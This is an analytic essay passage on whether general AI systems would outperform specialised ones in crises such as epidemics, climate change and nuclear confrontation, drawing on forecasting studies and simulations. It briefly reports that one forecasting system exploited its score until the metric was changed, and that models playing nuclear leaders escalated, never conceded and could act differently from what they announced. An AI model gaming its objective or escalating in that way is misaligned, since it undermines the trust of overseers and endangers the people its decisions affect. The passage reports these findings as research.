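In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models with a standard prompt, without the elaborate software of the best bots, would pass its professionals by mid-2027. The professionals are still slightly ahead, and too few questions have been scored to show that the teams are equal. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

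AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open competition that no AI had won before. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says a cup has only about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares the cups to exhibition matches.

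Speed may be a bigger advantage than accuracy. The same forecaster says a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. In a crisis, getting an equally accurate forecast three days earlier could help a great deal.

Most of these tests measure how well AI systems predict what will happen, but a government usually needs to know what would happen if it acted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). Experts there expected this ability to improve gradually and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

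Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Cities that close their schools may later have more deaths than other cities because the worst-hit cities are the ones that close schools. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI systems can tell causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing, and see what happens.

Forecasters also have trouble when the world stops resembling the past. Metaculus's standard prompt tells its bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, which is usually sensible. But Astral Codex Ten says that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. They could misjudge the start of a global crisis in the same way.

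### The version of premise 3 that survives

The strong version of premise 3 is false because no system, however intelligent, can take account of every factor and outcome in a large crisis. Governments and panels of scientists can't do it either, so this isn't a particular weakness of general AI.

The weak version can still be defended if it is restated as the claim that, with the same deadline and access to information, a general system would identify more of the factors that could change the decision, and predict their combined effects more accurately, than the best available alternative. The system would not have to consider irrelevant details, such as the colour of the walls, or predict events so far ahead that errors make the forecast useless. The claim could hold for a flood but not for a nuclear confrontation.

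The best alternative to a general system includes people who use AI tools. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate. To support the weak version, a general system would have to beat experts who have that kind of help, or match them at a speed they can't reach.

The forecasting results make the weak version plausible for questions that resolve within a few months. They don't yet show that general models predict the effects of a policy better than people do, and a government needs to know those effects when it decides whether to close schools.

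## How specialised and general systems have performed on real crises

Governments in a crisis have to do more than answer forecasting questions. AI systems have also read chest scans, controlled fusion experiments and predicted hospital admissions, and in simulations they have acted as mayors and presidents. Their results vary widely, and Hassabis's three conditions explain much of the variation.

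He told Manyika that problems qualify if they have a huge number of combinations to search, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective. Among these, he prefers problems whose solutions would open up new branches of research.

| Problem | Many combinations | Data or simulator | Clear objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a protein | Yes | About 150,000 known structures | Yes |
| Holding a fusion plasma in shape | Yes | Good simulator | Yes |
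| Forecasting hospital admissions | Yes | Years of weekly counts | Yes |
| Detecting COVID-19 in chest scans in 2020 | Yes | Many images of poor quality | Yes, but remote from doctors' decisions |
| Choosing restrictions in an epidemic | Yes | Rough simulators | Disputed |
| Managing a nuclear confrontation | Yes | Almost none | Disputed |

Nearly every hard problem meets the first condition, so problems differ mainly on the other two. AI has done best on the problems near the top of the table.

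### AlphaFold, drugs and vaccines

AlphaFold had barely enough known protein structures to learn from, but it can now predict a plausible structure for an unfamiliar protein within seconds. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put its predictions in a free public database.

A team at Oxford led by Matthew Higgins combined AlphaFold's predictions with laboratory measurements to work out the structure of Pfs48/45, a protein that the malaria parasite needs to reproduce inside mosquitoes. The structure helped the team decide which parts of the protein a vaccine should target.

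AlphaFold did little for the first COVID-19 vaccines. In February 2020 an American team published the structure of the virus's spike protein, which they had determined with an electron microscope. Vaccine designers already knew from related viruses how to stabilise the protein. DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions the following month, but they were for less studied proteins of the virus.

Knowing a protein's structure also helps only with an early step in drug development. It doesn't show what dose is safe or whether patients will recover, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. If AlphaFold cut two years from a 12-year development process, patients would still wait ten years. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 to design drugs with AlphaFold's successors, must run the same trials as any other drug company.

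Hassabis would like to shorten the laboratory work by simulating a cell. He suggests modelling a chain of reactions first and then perhaps a yeast cell, so that researchers could explore ideas on a computer and use the laboratory mainly to check the results. Even this ambitious system would be narrow, since it would model only biology.

### Controlling a fusion plasma

The fusion controller that Kavukcuoglu presented as a step towards AGI had a good simulator and a precise target. DeepMind's engineers trained it on a simulated reactor before connecting it to the real one in Lausanne, where it adjusted 19 magnetic coils. In results published in *Nature* in 2022, it held the plasma in several shapes and maintained two separate plasmas at once. Each experiment lasted only a few seconds.

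In 2024 a Princeton-led group reported a system that predicted a tear in the plasma about 300 milliseconds ahead and adjusted the reactor to avoid it.

No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid yet. Engineers still need walls that withstand years of radiation, a reliable supply of fuel, and a design cheap enough to build. Kavukcuoglu expected fusion as a whole to need a general algorithm, but so far progress on plasma control has come from narrow controllers.

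### Why the COVID-19 scan models failed

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hundreds of research teams trained narrow systems to detect the disease in X-rays and CT scans. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed this work in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021). They found 2,212 papers from 2020, kept the 62 that met basic quality standards, and concluded that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

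*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a separate *BMJ* review by Laure Wynants and colleagues, also covered models based on symptoms and blood tests. One update assessed 232 models and rated all of them at high or unclear risk of bias, though it identified two as promising.

Poor data caused many of these failures. Researchers merged public collections of images without realising that they overlapped, so the same scan could appear in both the training and test data. Other teams left out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have died, 30 have recovered and 60 are still in hospital. Leaving out the 60 gives a death rate of 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percent. If six of those 60 later die, the true rate is 16 percent.

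Some models also learned shortcuts. In one popular dataset, the X-rays of ordinary pneumonia came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. A model could score well by telling adults from children without learning anything about the virus.

Even accurate models might not have helped much, because many of them were built to detect infections that a swab test could detect. Doctors had more use for predictions of which patients would soon need a ventilator.

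A general system would help with some of these problems. If it had read the notes accompanying the children's X-rays, it could have warned the researchers about the images, and it could have asked doctors what they needed to know. A careful radiologist on the team could have done both. But a general system would still lack reliable scans that hospitals haven't collected or won't share, and it can learn shortcuts too.

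### Forecasting hospital admissions

Epidemic forecasting has better data and a fairer test. Each week, research teams send forecasts of hospital admissions, given as ranges as well as single figures, to hubs run with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The hubs combine these into an ensemble forecast and evaluate them using the weighted interval score, on which lower is better.

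The score for a 90 percent range is the width of the range plus 20 points for every admission the true figure falls above or below it. If a team predicts 100 to 140 admissions and there are 150, it scores 40 + 20 × 10 = 240. A more cautious team that predicts 80 to 180 scores 100. The full measure is a weighted average of the scores for ranges of several widths and the error of the central forecast.

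A specialised model can forecast flu very well, given time. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, which uses the kind of AI that generates images. It treats a flu season as an unfinished picture and fills in the coming weeks. The paper reports that Influpaint came 24th of 27 models in the 2023–24 season, when its 90 percent ranges contained the true figure only 72 percent of the time. A year later it came first of 36 on average error, though 11th on a relative measure. Its developers had several seasons to improve it, which they wouldn't have in a new pandemic.

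General models have been used to write epidemic forecasting software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model writes a program, tests it, and keeps developing the versions that score best. In a test on past COVID-19 hospital admissions from the 2024–25 season, its average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the CDC ensemble (lower is better).

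That comparison was unfair to the ensemble. Hospitals often report late, so the figures available on a given day change afterwards. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, note that the Google system used the corrected figures, which the human teams didn't have when they made their forecasts. In about 20 percent of cases, the latest figure later changed by no more than 1 percent, and the two performed equally well. Where it changed by more than 25 percent, Google's system appeared 31 percent better.

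Nine of the 1,430 forecasts accounted for a fifth of the reported advantage. In those nine, provisional data made the ensemble's forecasts badly wrong, and its average score was 189, against 88 for Google's system. Bracher and Funk attribute almost all of the gain to the leak. An AI system that writes expert-level software can still get a misleading result if people test it on the wrong data, much as happened with the COVID-19 scans.

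A revised version then forecast the 2025–26 season in real time, before later corrections to the data were available. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (2026) that it consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes lung infections. Bracher and Funk confirm that it topped all three leaderboards. It also coped with RSV, for which there was little past data.

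This is the best evidence so far that a general model can help with a real public health problem. The model worked by producing specialised programs, and people had already given it a clear score to improve. Martinson and colleagues found that the system could exploit the score unless they measured errors on a logarithmic scale.

### Adding knowledge of people and new variants

Other researchers combine a language model with an epidemic model. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), the language model estimates how much contact people will have next week. The epidemic model calculates the resulting infections, which the language model uses to estimate contact for the week after. The combined system includes how the spread of a disease and people's reactions to it affect each other, which most narrow models leave out.

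The researchers tested the combination on 13 successive weeks in autumn 2020, forecasting four weeks ahead each time. Its average weighted interval score, where lower is better, was 1,298. The same epidemic model scored 2,443 when it used data on people's movements instead, and three statistical methods scored between 3,047 and 4,148.

The gap probably overstates the benefit. The version with movement data had to assume that contacts would stay the same for four weeks, even as a lockdown began and ended. Although the researchers withheld later case data, a language model may have learned from its training texts what happened in late 2020. A real-time test would rule this out, as it did for Google's system.

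New variants are a problem for any forecaster that relies on past data. The system in *EpiEvolve* (2026) records its own errors each week, turns recurring ones into rules, and looks up similar past situations when the pattern of the disease changes. It recovered from such changes faster than the comparison systems, and its advantage was largest when conditions were least familiar. Its developers did not have to retrain the language model, which would be useful in a fast-moving epidemic.

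Some of these systems give rather broad forecasts. The survey *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) describes PandemicLLM, which sorts the coming trend in each American state's hospital admissions into one of five categories, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. These categories don't give hospital managers the number they would want when ordering beds.

### General, specialised and combined systems compared

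*Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs* (Makkuni and Joshi, 2026) compared how well a language model, standard statistical methods and a combination of the two forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations in 60 Pennsylvania counties. Each method used eight weeks of data to predict the ninth.

In the combination, the language model predicted three related quantities: intensive-care beds, ventilator use, and internet searches about losing smell or taste. A statistical model then used these to make a forecast. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the forecast might be 5, plus 0.9 times this week's patients, plus 0.5 times the predicted number of people on ventilators. With 100 patients this week and 20 people predicted to be on ventilators, the forecast would be 5 + 90 + 10 = 105.

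The language model alone followed the broad trends but did not consistently beat simple methods. The combination made fewer large errors than the comparable statistical model in several settings, but did not beat the simplest methods everywhere. Makkuni and Joshi conclude that language models are most useful as part of a structured system.

However, the language model tested on its own received only a county's name and eight numbers, without the wider context that is supposed to be a general model's advantage. The study is therefore good evidence for combining the two kinds of system, but weaker evidence against using a general model by itself.

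Makkuni and Joshi also note that the most accurate forecasting method can be useless for decisions. For weekly forecasts, the most accurate method is often to assume that next week will be the same as this week. If a county has 100 patients, then 200, then 400, that method predicts 100 for the second week and 200 for the third, so a hospital relying on it would always prepare for the previous week's number of patients.

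A general model can also choose among specialised ones. *EpiGuard* (2026) presents an agent that assesses written evidence, selects from a pool of forecasting models and writes a report. In one case study of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, it detected a rise in cases before the official outbreak notice. One success doesn't show how often such a system would raise false alarms.

### Language models as mayors and state advisers

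Predicting admissions doesn't require deciding how to respond to them. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) had GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, play Jennifer, the mayor of a city of a million people, who decides each week how far to restrict businesses. The experiment resembles Dörner's simulated town of Lohhausen, except that the mayor controls only one policy.

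The rate at which the infection spreads in the simulation is

β = β₀ × b × (1 − 0.8G) × ε

where β₀ is the natural rate, G is the level of restrictions from 0 to 1, b is the effect of people's own caution, and ε is daily chance variation. At the start, each infected person passes the disease to two others on average. Restrictions of 0.625 would halve this to one, so cases would stop growing. In the more complicated version of the city, people also become careful without being told to. When there are 2,000 new cases a day, their caution alone halves the rate.

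The AI mayor mostly tightened restrictions when cases rose and relaxed them when cases fell. Adding to its instructions a short paragraph about feedback made a large difference. The paragraph explained, for example, that infections lead to more infections and that today's restrictions affect cases later. In the simpler city, where people don't change their behaviour on their own, total cases over the year fell by about a third.

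Averaging the decisions of ten copies of the mayor increased cases by about a third without this paragraph and cut them roughly in half with it. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan attribute the increase to occasional bad decisions. If nine copies choose restrictions of 0.65, each infected person infects 0.96 others and the outbreak shrinks. If the tenth chooses zero, the average restriction falls to 0.585, each infected person infects about 1.06 others, and the outbreak grows.

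The model had trouble with feedback and delay, as people do, but a few sentences helped it considerably. It had probably already learned the facts in the paragraph, since they appear in any introduction to epidemics, but it didn't use them until someone pointed them out. A leading model might not need the reminder. The experiment also measured the mayor's performance mainly by cases, but stricter rules cost people their income, so fewer cases don't necessarily mean a better policy.

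In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave each of several American states its own AI adviser. The advisers exchanged information and controlled when travellers from other states could enter, but not the total number. For example, if 80,000 people were due to arrive from a neighbouring state over eight weeks, an adviser could let in 5,000 in the first week and more later.

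The simulation used data from April to December 2020. Across five states, it produced 25.7 percent fewer infections and 34 percent fewer deaths than actually occurred. It also did better than travel rules based on expert judgment. But each infected person still infected more than one other on average, so the epidemic kept growing.

Under a different travel rule, the states' separate decisions worked against one another. Each state could halve the traffic from one high-risk state, but those travellers then went elsewhere. Infections fell by more than half in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas and rose by more than 10 percent in Arizona and Virginia. Nobody was diverted when every adviser picked the same high-risk state, but the advisers didn't always agree. General models in separate offices had the same coordination problem that defenders of general AI see in specialised systems.

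The simulated governments also had powers that American states lack, such as deciding how many people may arrive from Texas in a given week. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that politics, administration and imperfect compliance would reduce the effect, and they didn't include vaccines, masks or testing in the simulation.

### A simulated town's economy

A crisis usually disrupts the economy as well. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated the lakeside district of Pokhara, a tourist town in Nepal. A hundred AI agents worked, shopped and ran businesses there, and the software tracked every rupee. The agents ran mainly on Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that anyone can download.

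When tourists arrived 12 times as often, business revenue rose 4.62-fold, but wages barely moved and the owners changed only about 0.3 percent of the 3,981 prices on their menus. In a real town, some of the extra revenue would probably reach workers, and prices would probably rise. The owners could have raised wages or prices at any time. In a typical run, the agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in 28,000 actions.

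The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. About 13 simulated days later, the recipients still had 96.7 percent of the money. Studies of real households usually find that people spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall, though often over a longer period.

A government that tested a relief payment on this town would get a badly misleading answer. If everyone spends 35 percent of any extra income, a payment of 100 rupees leads to 35 rupees of spending, then about 12 more when the shopkeepers spend their share, and eventually a total of about 54. If everyone spends 3.5 percent, the total is less than 4.

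Replacing Qwen with another small model changed every outcome the researchers measured, so the result may reflect particular models more than AI in general. Other simulations look more realistic. In *SimCity* (2025), language models act as households, firms, a central bank and a government, and the simulated economy reproduces well-known economic patterns. But its developers didn't fit it to real data, and they say it doesn't predict reality.

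### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three general models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. All three are older than the leading models of late 2026. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side that had the accident was informed.

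The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose full nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

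GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it was passive and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain all of the change.

The models often understood their opponents well but still misjudged what they would do. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike. But it gave this possibility too little weight, predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and lost to a nuclear attack on that turn.

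These games are poor evidence of how a model would advise a real president. They ended with a winner and a loser, which rewards aggression, and the instructions described one of the leaders as tolerant of risk. Payne did not have people play the same games, but he cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that wide knowledge of history and strategy makes a system cautious.

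### What a test of a whole crisis would need

None of these studies compares a general model, a set of specialised models and a general model with specialised tools across a whole crisis. The hospital study in Pennsylvania comes closest, but it covers only forecasts of one number, one week ahead. The simulated mayors and presidents made decisions within their games, but those studies did not compare them with specialised systems.

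Most tests of disaster response are even narrower. *DisasistQA* (2026) tested 20 language models on disaster management questions. Even the strongest models did worse when the documents they were given included plausible but irrelevant passages, and a model's rank on general tests did not reliably predict its rank on these questions. *DisasterBench* (2026) tests whether models can plan a response with a given set of software tools, and warns against taking good results as evidence that a model can manage a disaster reliably.

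A better test would supply information as it arrives in a real emergency, with gaps, late corrections and irrelevant reports. *Obshazard-bench* (2026), which covers disasters in 62 countries, criticises earlier tests for relying mostly on still images or before-and-after pairs. Responders also need early warnings, updates as a disaster develops, and estimates of the harm to people and the economy.

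Organisers would give each arrangement the same deadline, data and computing budget, and include a team of officials who could use ordinary AI tools. They would have to agree beforehand on how to weigh deaths against lost schooling and income. The instructions should leave out some interactions, like the one between school meals and infection, to test whether a system can discover them.

The simulated public would also have to be realistic. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study with emergency planners, one participant complained that existing tools represent a "blank human", without the relationships and roles that affect how people respond to instructions. Language models can add some of these details, but their behaviour varies from run to run and is hard to check against reality.

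The test would also need to last long enough to capture slow changes. In the Pokhara simulation, Regmi and colleagues found that agents' wealth after two weeks had a rank correlation of 0.964 with their wealth at the start, so their ranking seemed almost fixed. In a single run of 26 weeks, the correlation fell to 0.752.

Separating skill from luck would take many runs. Suppose the best arrangement reduces losses by 10 points on average, while chance makes individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 40. By a common rule of thumb, the organisers would need about 16 × (40 ÷ 10)² = 256 runs of each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer if every arrangement faced the same sequence of simulated accidents.

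Health agencies could also run the different systems during a real outbreak and seal each recommendation on the day it is made. This would prevent the kind of leak that spoiled Google's first result. But officials can carry out only one plan, so they would have to estimate what the others would have achieved.

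## Whether better analysis is what crisis response lacks

In the simulations, a mayor's decision took effect as soon as the model made it. Real officials need money, staff, legal powers and other people's cooperation, and sometimes they already know what to do. The 2011 famine in Somalia counts against premise 4, which is that better analysis of a crisis would lead to better handling of it. Forecasters began warning of a severe food shortage in the second half of 2010, but most of the aid came only after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011, and about 260,000 people died. An armed group, al-Shabaab, also kept many aid agencies out of the worst-hit areas, which a more accurate forecast would not have changed.

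### How much time faster analysis can save

If analysis takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole response speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a response takes 100 days, 20 of them for analysis. If analysis becomes ten times faster, it takes 2 days and the whole response takes 82, which is 1.22 times faster. If analysis becomes instantaneous, the response still takes 80 days, which is only 1.25 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

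The formula leaves out any improvement in the decision itself. In the hypothetical epidemic, a system that suggested combining food aid with school closures would be useful even if it took as long as the specialists. The formula also assumes that the system only does analysis.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Jones (2025) drops that last assumption. He treats research as a set of tasks in which slow ones delay the rest, and he lets a laboratory move its money to whichever tasks are slowest. If machines account for a third of spending, making them infinitely productive at their present tasks multiplies the rate of progress by 2.25. If AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks people do now, that multiple rises to 4, and if it takes over nine-tenths, to 225.

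This is a good argument for generality, because a system that can do most of the tasks removes bottlenecks that a brilliant specialist would leave in place. But Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking. He warns that progress may speed up only modestly in drug development, where much of the work is experiments.

### The COVID-19 vaccine

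The Covid-19 vaccine that Moderna developed with the US National Institutes of Health is a good test of whether crisis response lacks better analysis, because it was designed so quickly. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the designers settled on a vaccine two days later. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, eleven months later.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
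|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing a trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials of safety and dose | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first results | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| More follow-up and the regulators' review | 16 November–18 December | 32 |

Thanks to earlier research on related viruses, design took only 2 of the 342 days, so an instant design would have shortened the whole process by about 0.6%.

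In the large trial, researchers gave about 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and waited for some of them to catch the disease. The first results came after 95 had fallen ill, 90 of them in the placebo group. Better analysis could not have made them fall ill sooner. Researchers could have infected vaccinated volunteers on purpose, as some campaigners proposed, but whether to do so was an ethical decision. Governments saved a lot of time because they were willing to risk money on factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

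In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says that regulators took nine months to approve the mRNA vaccines and arguably should have taken about two. Nine months is roughly the time from the first injection in March to approval. Two months from that injection was mid-May, ten weeks before the large trial began, so regulators would have had to approve the vaccine on evidence from a small number of people. Approval then might have saved many lives, but whether it would have been right depends on how much risk a regulator should take with healthy people.

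Better analysis might have helped more if it had shown which antibody levels protect people, because researchers can measure antibodies within weeks. Regulators later authorised updated COVID-19 vaccines largely on this kind of evidence. But the evidence came from studying people who had been vaccinated or infected, and there were very few of them in early 2020.

The delays continued after authorisation. A year later, factories had made billions of doses, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received one. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply.

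### Problems with no agreed objective

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, explained in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) why expert analysis so often fails to settle public questions. They called problems such as solving an equation or winning a game of chess "tame" because everyone can tell when someone has succeeded. They argued that most public policy problems are "wicked", meaning that people can't agree on what the problem is, it has no clear end point, and solutions are better or worse instead of right or wrong. Each attempt also changes the situation, so planners can't experiment freely.

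People may blame street crime on too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity, and the explanation they choose largely determines the remedy they want.

Perfect forecasts don't remove this kind of disagreement. Suppose a country with a million pupils can close its schools for ten weeks and have 1,000 deaths, or close them for two weeks and have 1,200. The longer closure saves 200 lives but loses 8 million pupil-weeks of schooling, which is 40,000 weeks, or about 1,000 school years, per life saved. Someone should choose the longer closure only if they think a life is worth more than that. A general system could work out this figure and explain it clearly, but it can't find in the data how much schooling a life is worth.

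Voting doesn't always supply an objective either. Suppose three equally large groups rank three plans: strict restrictions, mild ones and none.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Strict | Mild | None |
| Group B | Mild | None | Strict |
| Group C | None | Strict | Mild |

Group C might be shopkeepers who want to stay open but would rather close briefly than lose customers for months. Two of the three groups prefer strict restrictions to mild ones, two prefer mild restrictions to none, and two prefer no restrictions to strict ones. Whichever plan the government adopts, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

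People do sometimes agree on an objective, given time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how American patients, doctors and other experts worked out new rules for allocating donated kidneys. The rules weigh ten variables, and both doctors and patients' groups praised them, but the process took 20 years.

Defenders of general AI can reply that better analysis often reduces the disagreement. If a system found a way to ventilate classrooms that kept deaths at 1,000 with only two weeks of closure, both sides would prefer it, and nobody would have to decide what a school year is worth. Many problems within a crisis are also tame, in that people agree on the goal. People who disagree about lockdowns can still agree that a vaccine should prevent disease.

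### When each country gains by leaving the cost to others

Even when governments agree on the goal, each may prefer that the others pay for it. Many effective climate measures are already known, including closing coal plants, insulating buildings and stopping methane leaks. Suppose ten equal countries can each spend $10 billion on such measures. Each country's spending prevents $30 billion of damage, and the benefit is split equally among the ten, so every country gains $3 billion. The table shows one country's net gain in billions of dollars.

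| | The other nine cut emissions | The other nine do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| This country cuts | 20 | −7 |
| This country does nothing | 27 | 0 |

The country is $7 billion better off doing nothing, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, each ends up with nothing instead of the $20 billion it could have had.

An AI adviser that understood this perfectly and served only one government's interests would recommend doing nothing. Giving every government such an adviser wouldn't help, and it could make things worse if some governments had been cutting emissions out of habit or goodwill.

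One remedy, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus in 2015, is for countries with strong climate policies to form a club and put tariffs on imports from countries outside it. If the nine impose tariffs that cost the tenth $8 billion, doing nothing earns it $19 billion instead of $27 billion, and cutting emissions becomes the better choice. A general AI system could help set the tariffs and detect cheating from satellite pictures, but enough governments would still have to form the club and accept the trade disputes it caused.

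Another remedy is invention. If research cuts the cost of each country's measures from $10 billion to $2 billion, every country gains by acting alone and no treaty is necessary. This is the best case for AI in climate policy, and the large fall in the price of solar panels shows that such reductions are possible. Real countries also differ in size and get local benefits such as cleaner air, so some have cut emissions without waiting for everyone else.

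### Slow adoption and postponed action

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that even a very capable AI system would change society quickly. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a long causal chain connects an improvement in AI to its effects, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system rather than when a company develops it. They think this would be true even if AI learned to improve itself. *Lab vs. Life* quotes their prediction that the major economic and social effects will come "on the timescale of decades".

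One of their comparisons is with electric power in factories. Owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work around this change. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan notes that about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has probably grown since then.

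An emergency can shorten this process. In March 2020, many doctors and schools moved online within weeks, after years of slow adoption. But they used software and internet connections that already existed. A health ministry that started connecting its records to an AI system during an epidemic would probably find it much harder.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objects on political grounds. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will supposedly solve everything takes priority over any other solution. Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed concern about data centres' emissions by saying that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. AI Now answers that climate action needs political will, international cooperation and help for people who lose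 their homes, and that the promise of a technical solution obscures these needs.

Schmidt's argument depends on what AGI would contribute. If AGI would invent energy so cheap that countries adopt it without a treaty, their failure to coordinate matters much less. But if it would only produce better climate plans, the same governments would have to carry them out, which Schmidt has already said they can't do.

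The promise may also persuade people to wait. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, ask what happens if fusion power developed with AI comes too late or isn't enough. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If governments did nothing new for ten years while they waited for fusion, emissions over that time would total about 400 billion tonnes, enough to warm the planet by nearly 0.2°C. Most of that warming would last for centuries, even if fusion then arrived on time.

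Someone could accept this objection to relying on general AI and still want to build the system. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two philosophers whom Müller and Spielkamp criticise, partly agree with the objection. They say that some challenges will come before an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals agree with people's, can help, and that work on some solutions has to start well in advance. They still find it tempting to rely on such a system to solve other problems.

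### Amodei on working around the limits

Amodei accepts much of this. He suggests considering the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. More pilots don't help an air force that has too few planes, and a very intelligent system may likewise lack something else it needs. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, unpredictable systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

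But he expects intelligence to work around many of these limits over time. A system might learn from cells in a dish what would otherwise take slow animal experiments, design an instrument to collect missing data, or improve how clinical trials are run. He points out that many trials are large and slow because the drugs barely work, and that a drug with an obvious effect goes through faster.

Amodei also objects to treating AI as a tool for data analysis. He imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments, controls laboratory robots and directs human assistants, so it would speed up many of the steps treated as fixed under Amdahl's law. He uses CRISPR, a method of editing genes, to show how long a lack of ideas can delay progress. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. He guesses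 that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, since experiments have to be done in sequence.

That timescale suits some crises much better than others. Ten years of faster research could make a great difference to climate change, or to a pandemic that starts after that. It would do little for a pandemic that has already started, and nothing for a nuclear confrontation. General AI would therefore help most before an emergency, for example by preparing vaccines against whole families of viruses.

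His case is also strongest in medicine. He says that new treatments have an unusually good record of reaching people once they exist, whereas regulation and misplaced fears have held back technologies such as nuclear power. Unlike his other limits, some human constraints are deliberate. He suggests, for example, creating jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. Rules that allow faster trials might be an improvement, but the people who bear the risk may want a say in them.

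### Whether AI could help people agree

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper mainly about life expectancy, Bostrom (2026) suggests that AI could supply some of the missing agreement. He says an aligned superintelligence could advise on the likely consequences of world-scale decisions and "help coordinate efforts to avoid war". He doesn't explain how, but a well-known theory of war suggests one way.

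The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states fight when war harms both sides. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, a war would do each country damage worth 10, and country A has a 60 percent chance of winning. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. But if A believes its chance is 80 percent, it will demand at least 70, and if B believes A's chance is 50 percent, it will concede at most 60. Then no deal satisfies both countries, and they may fight.

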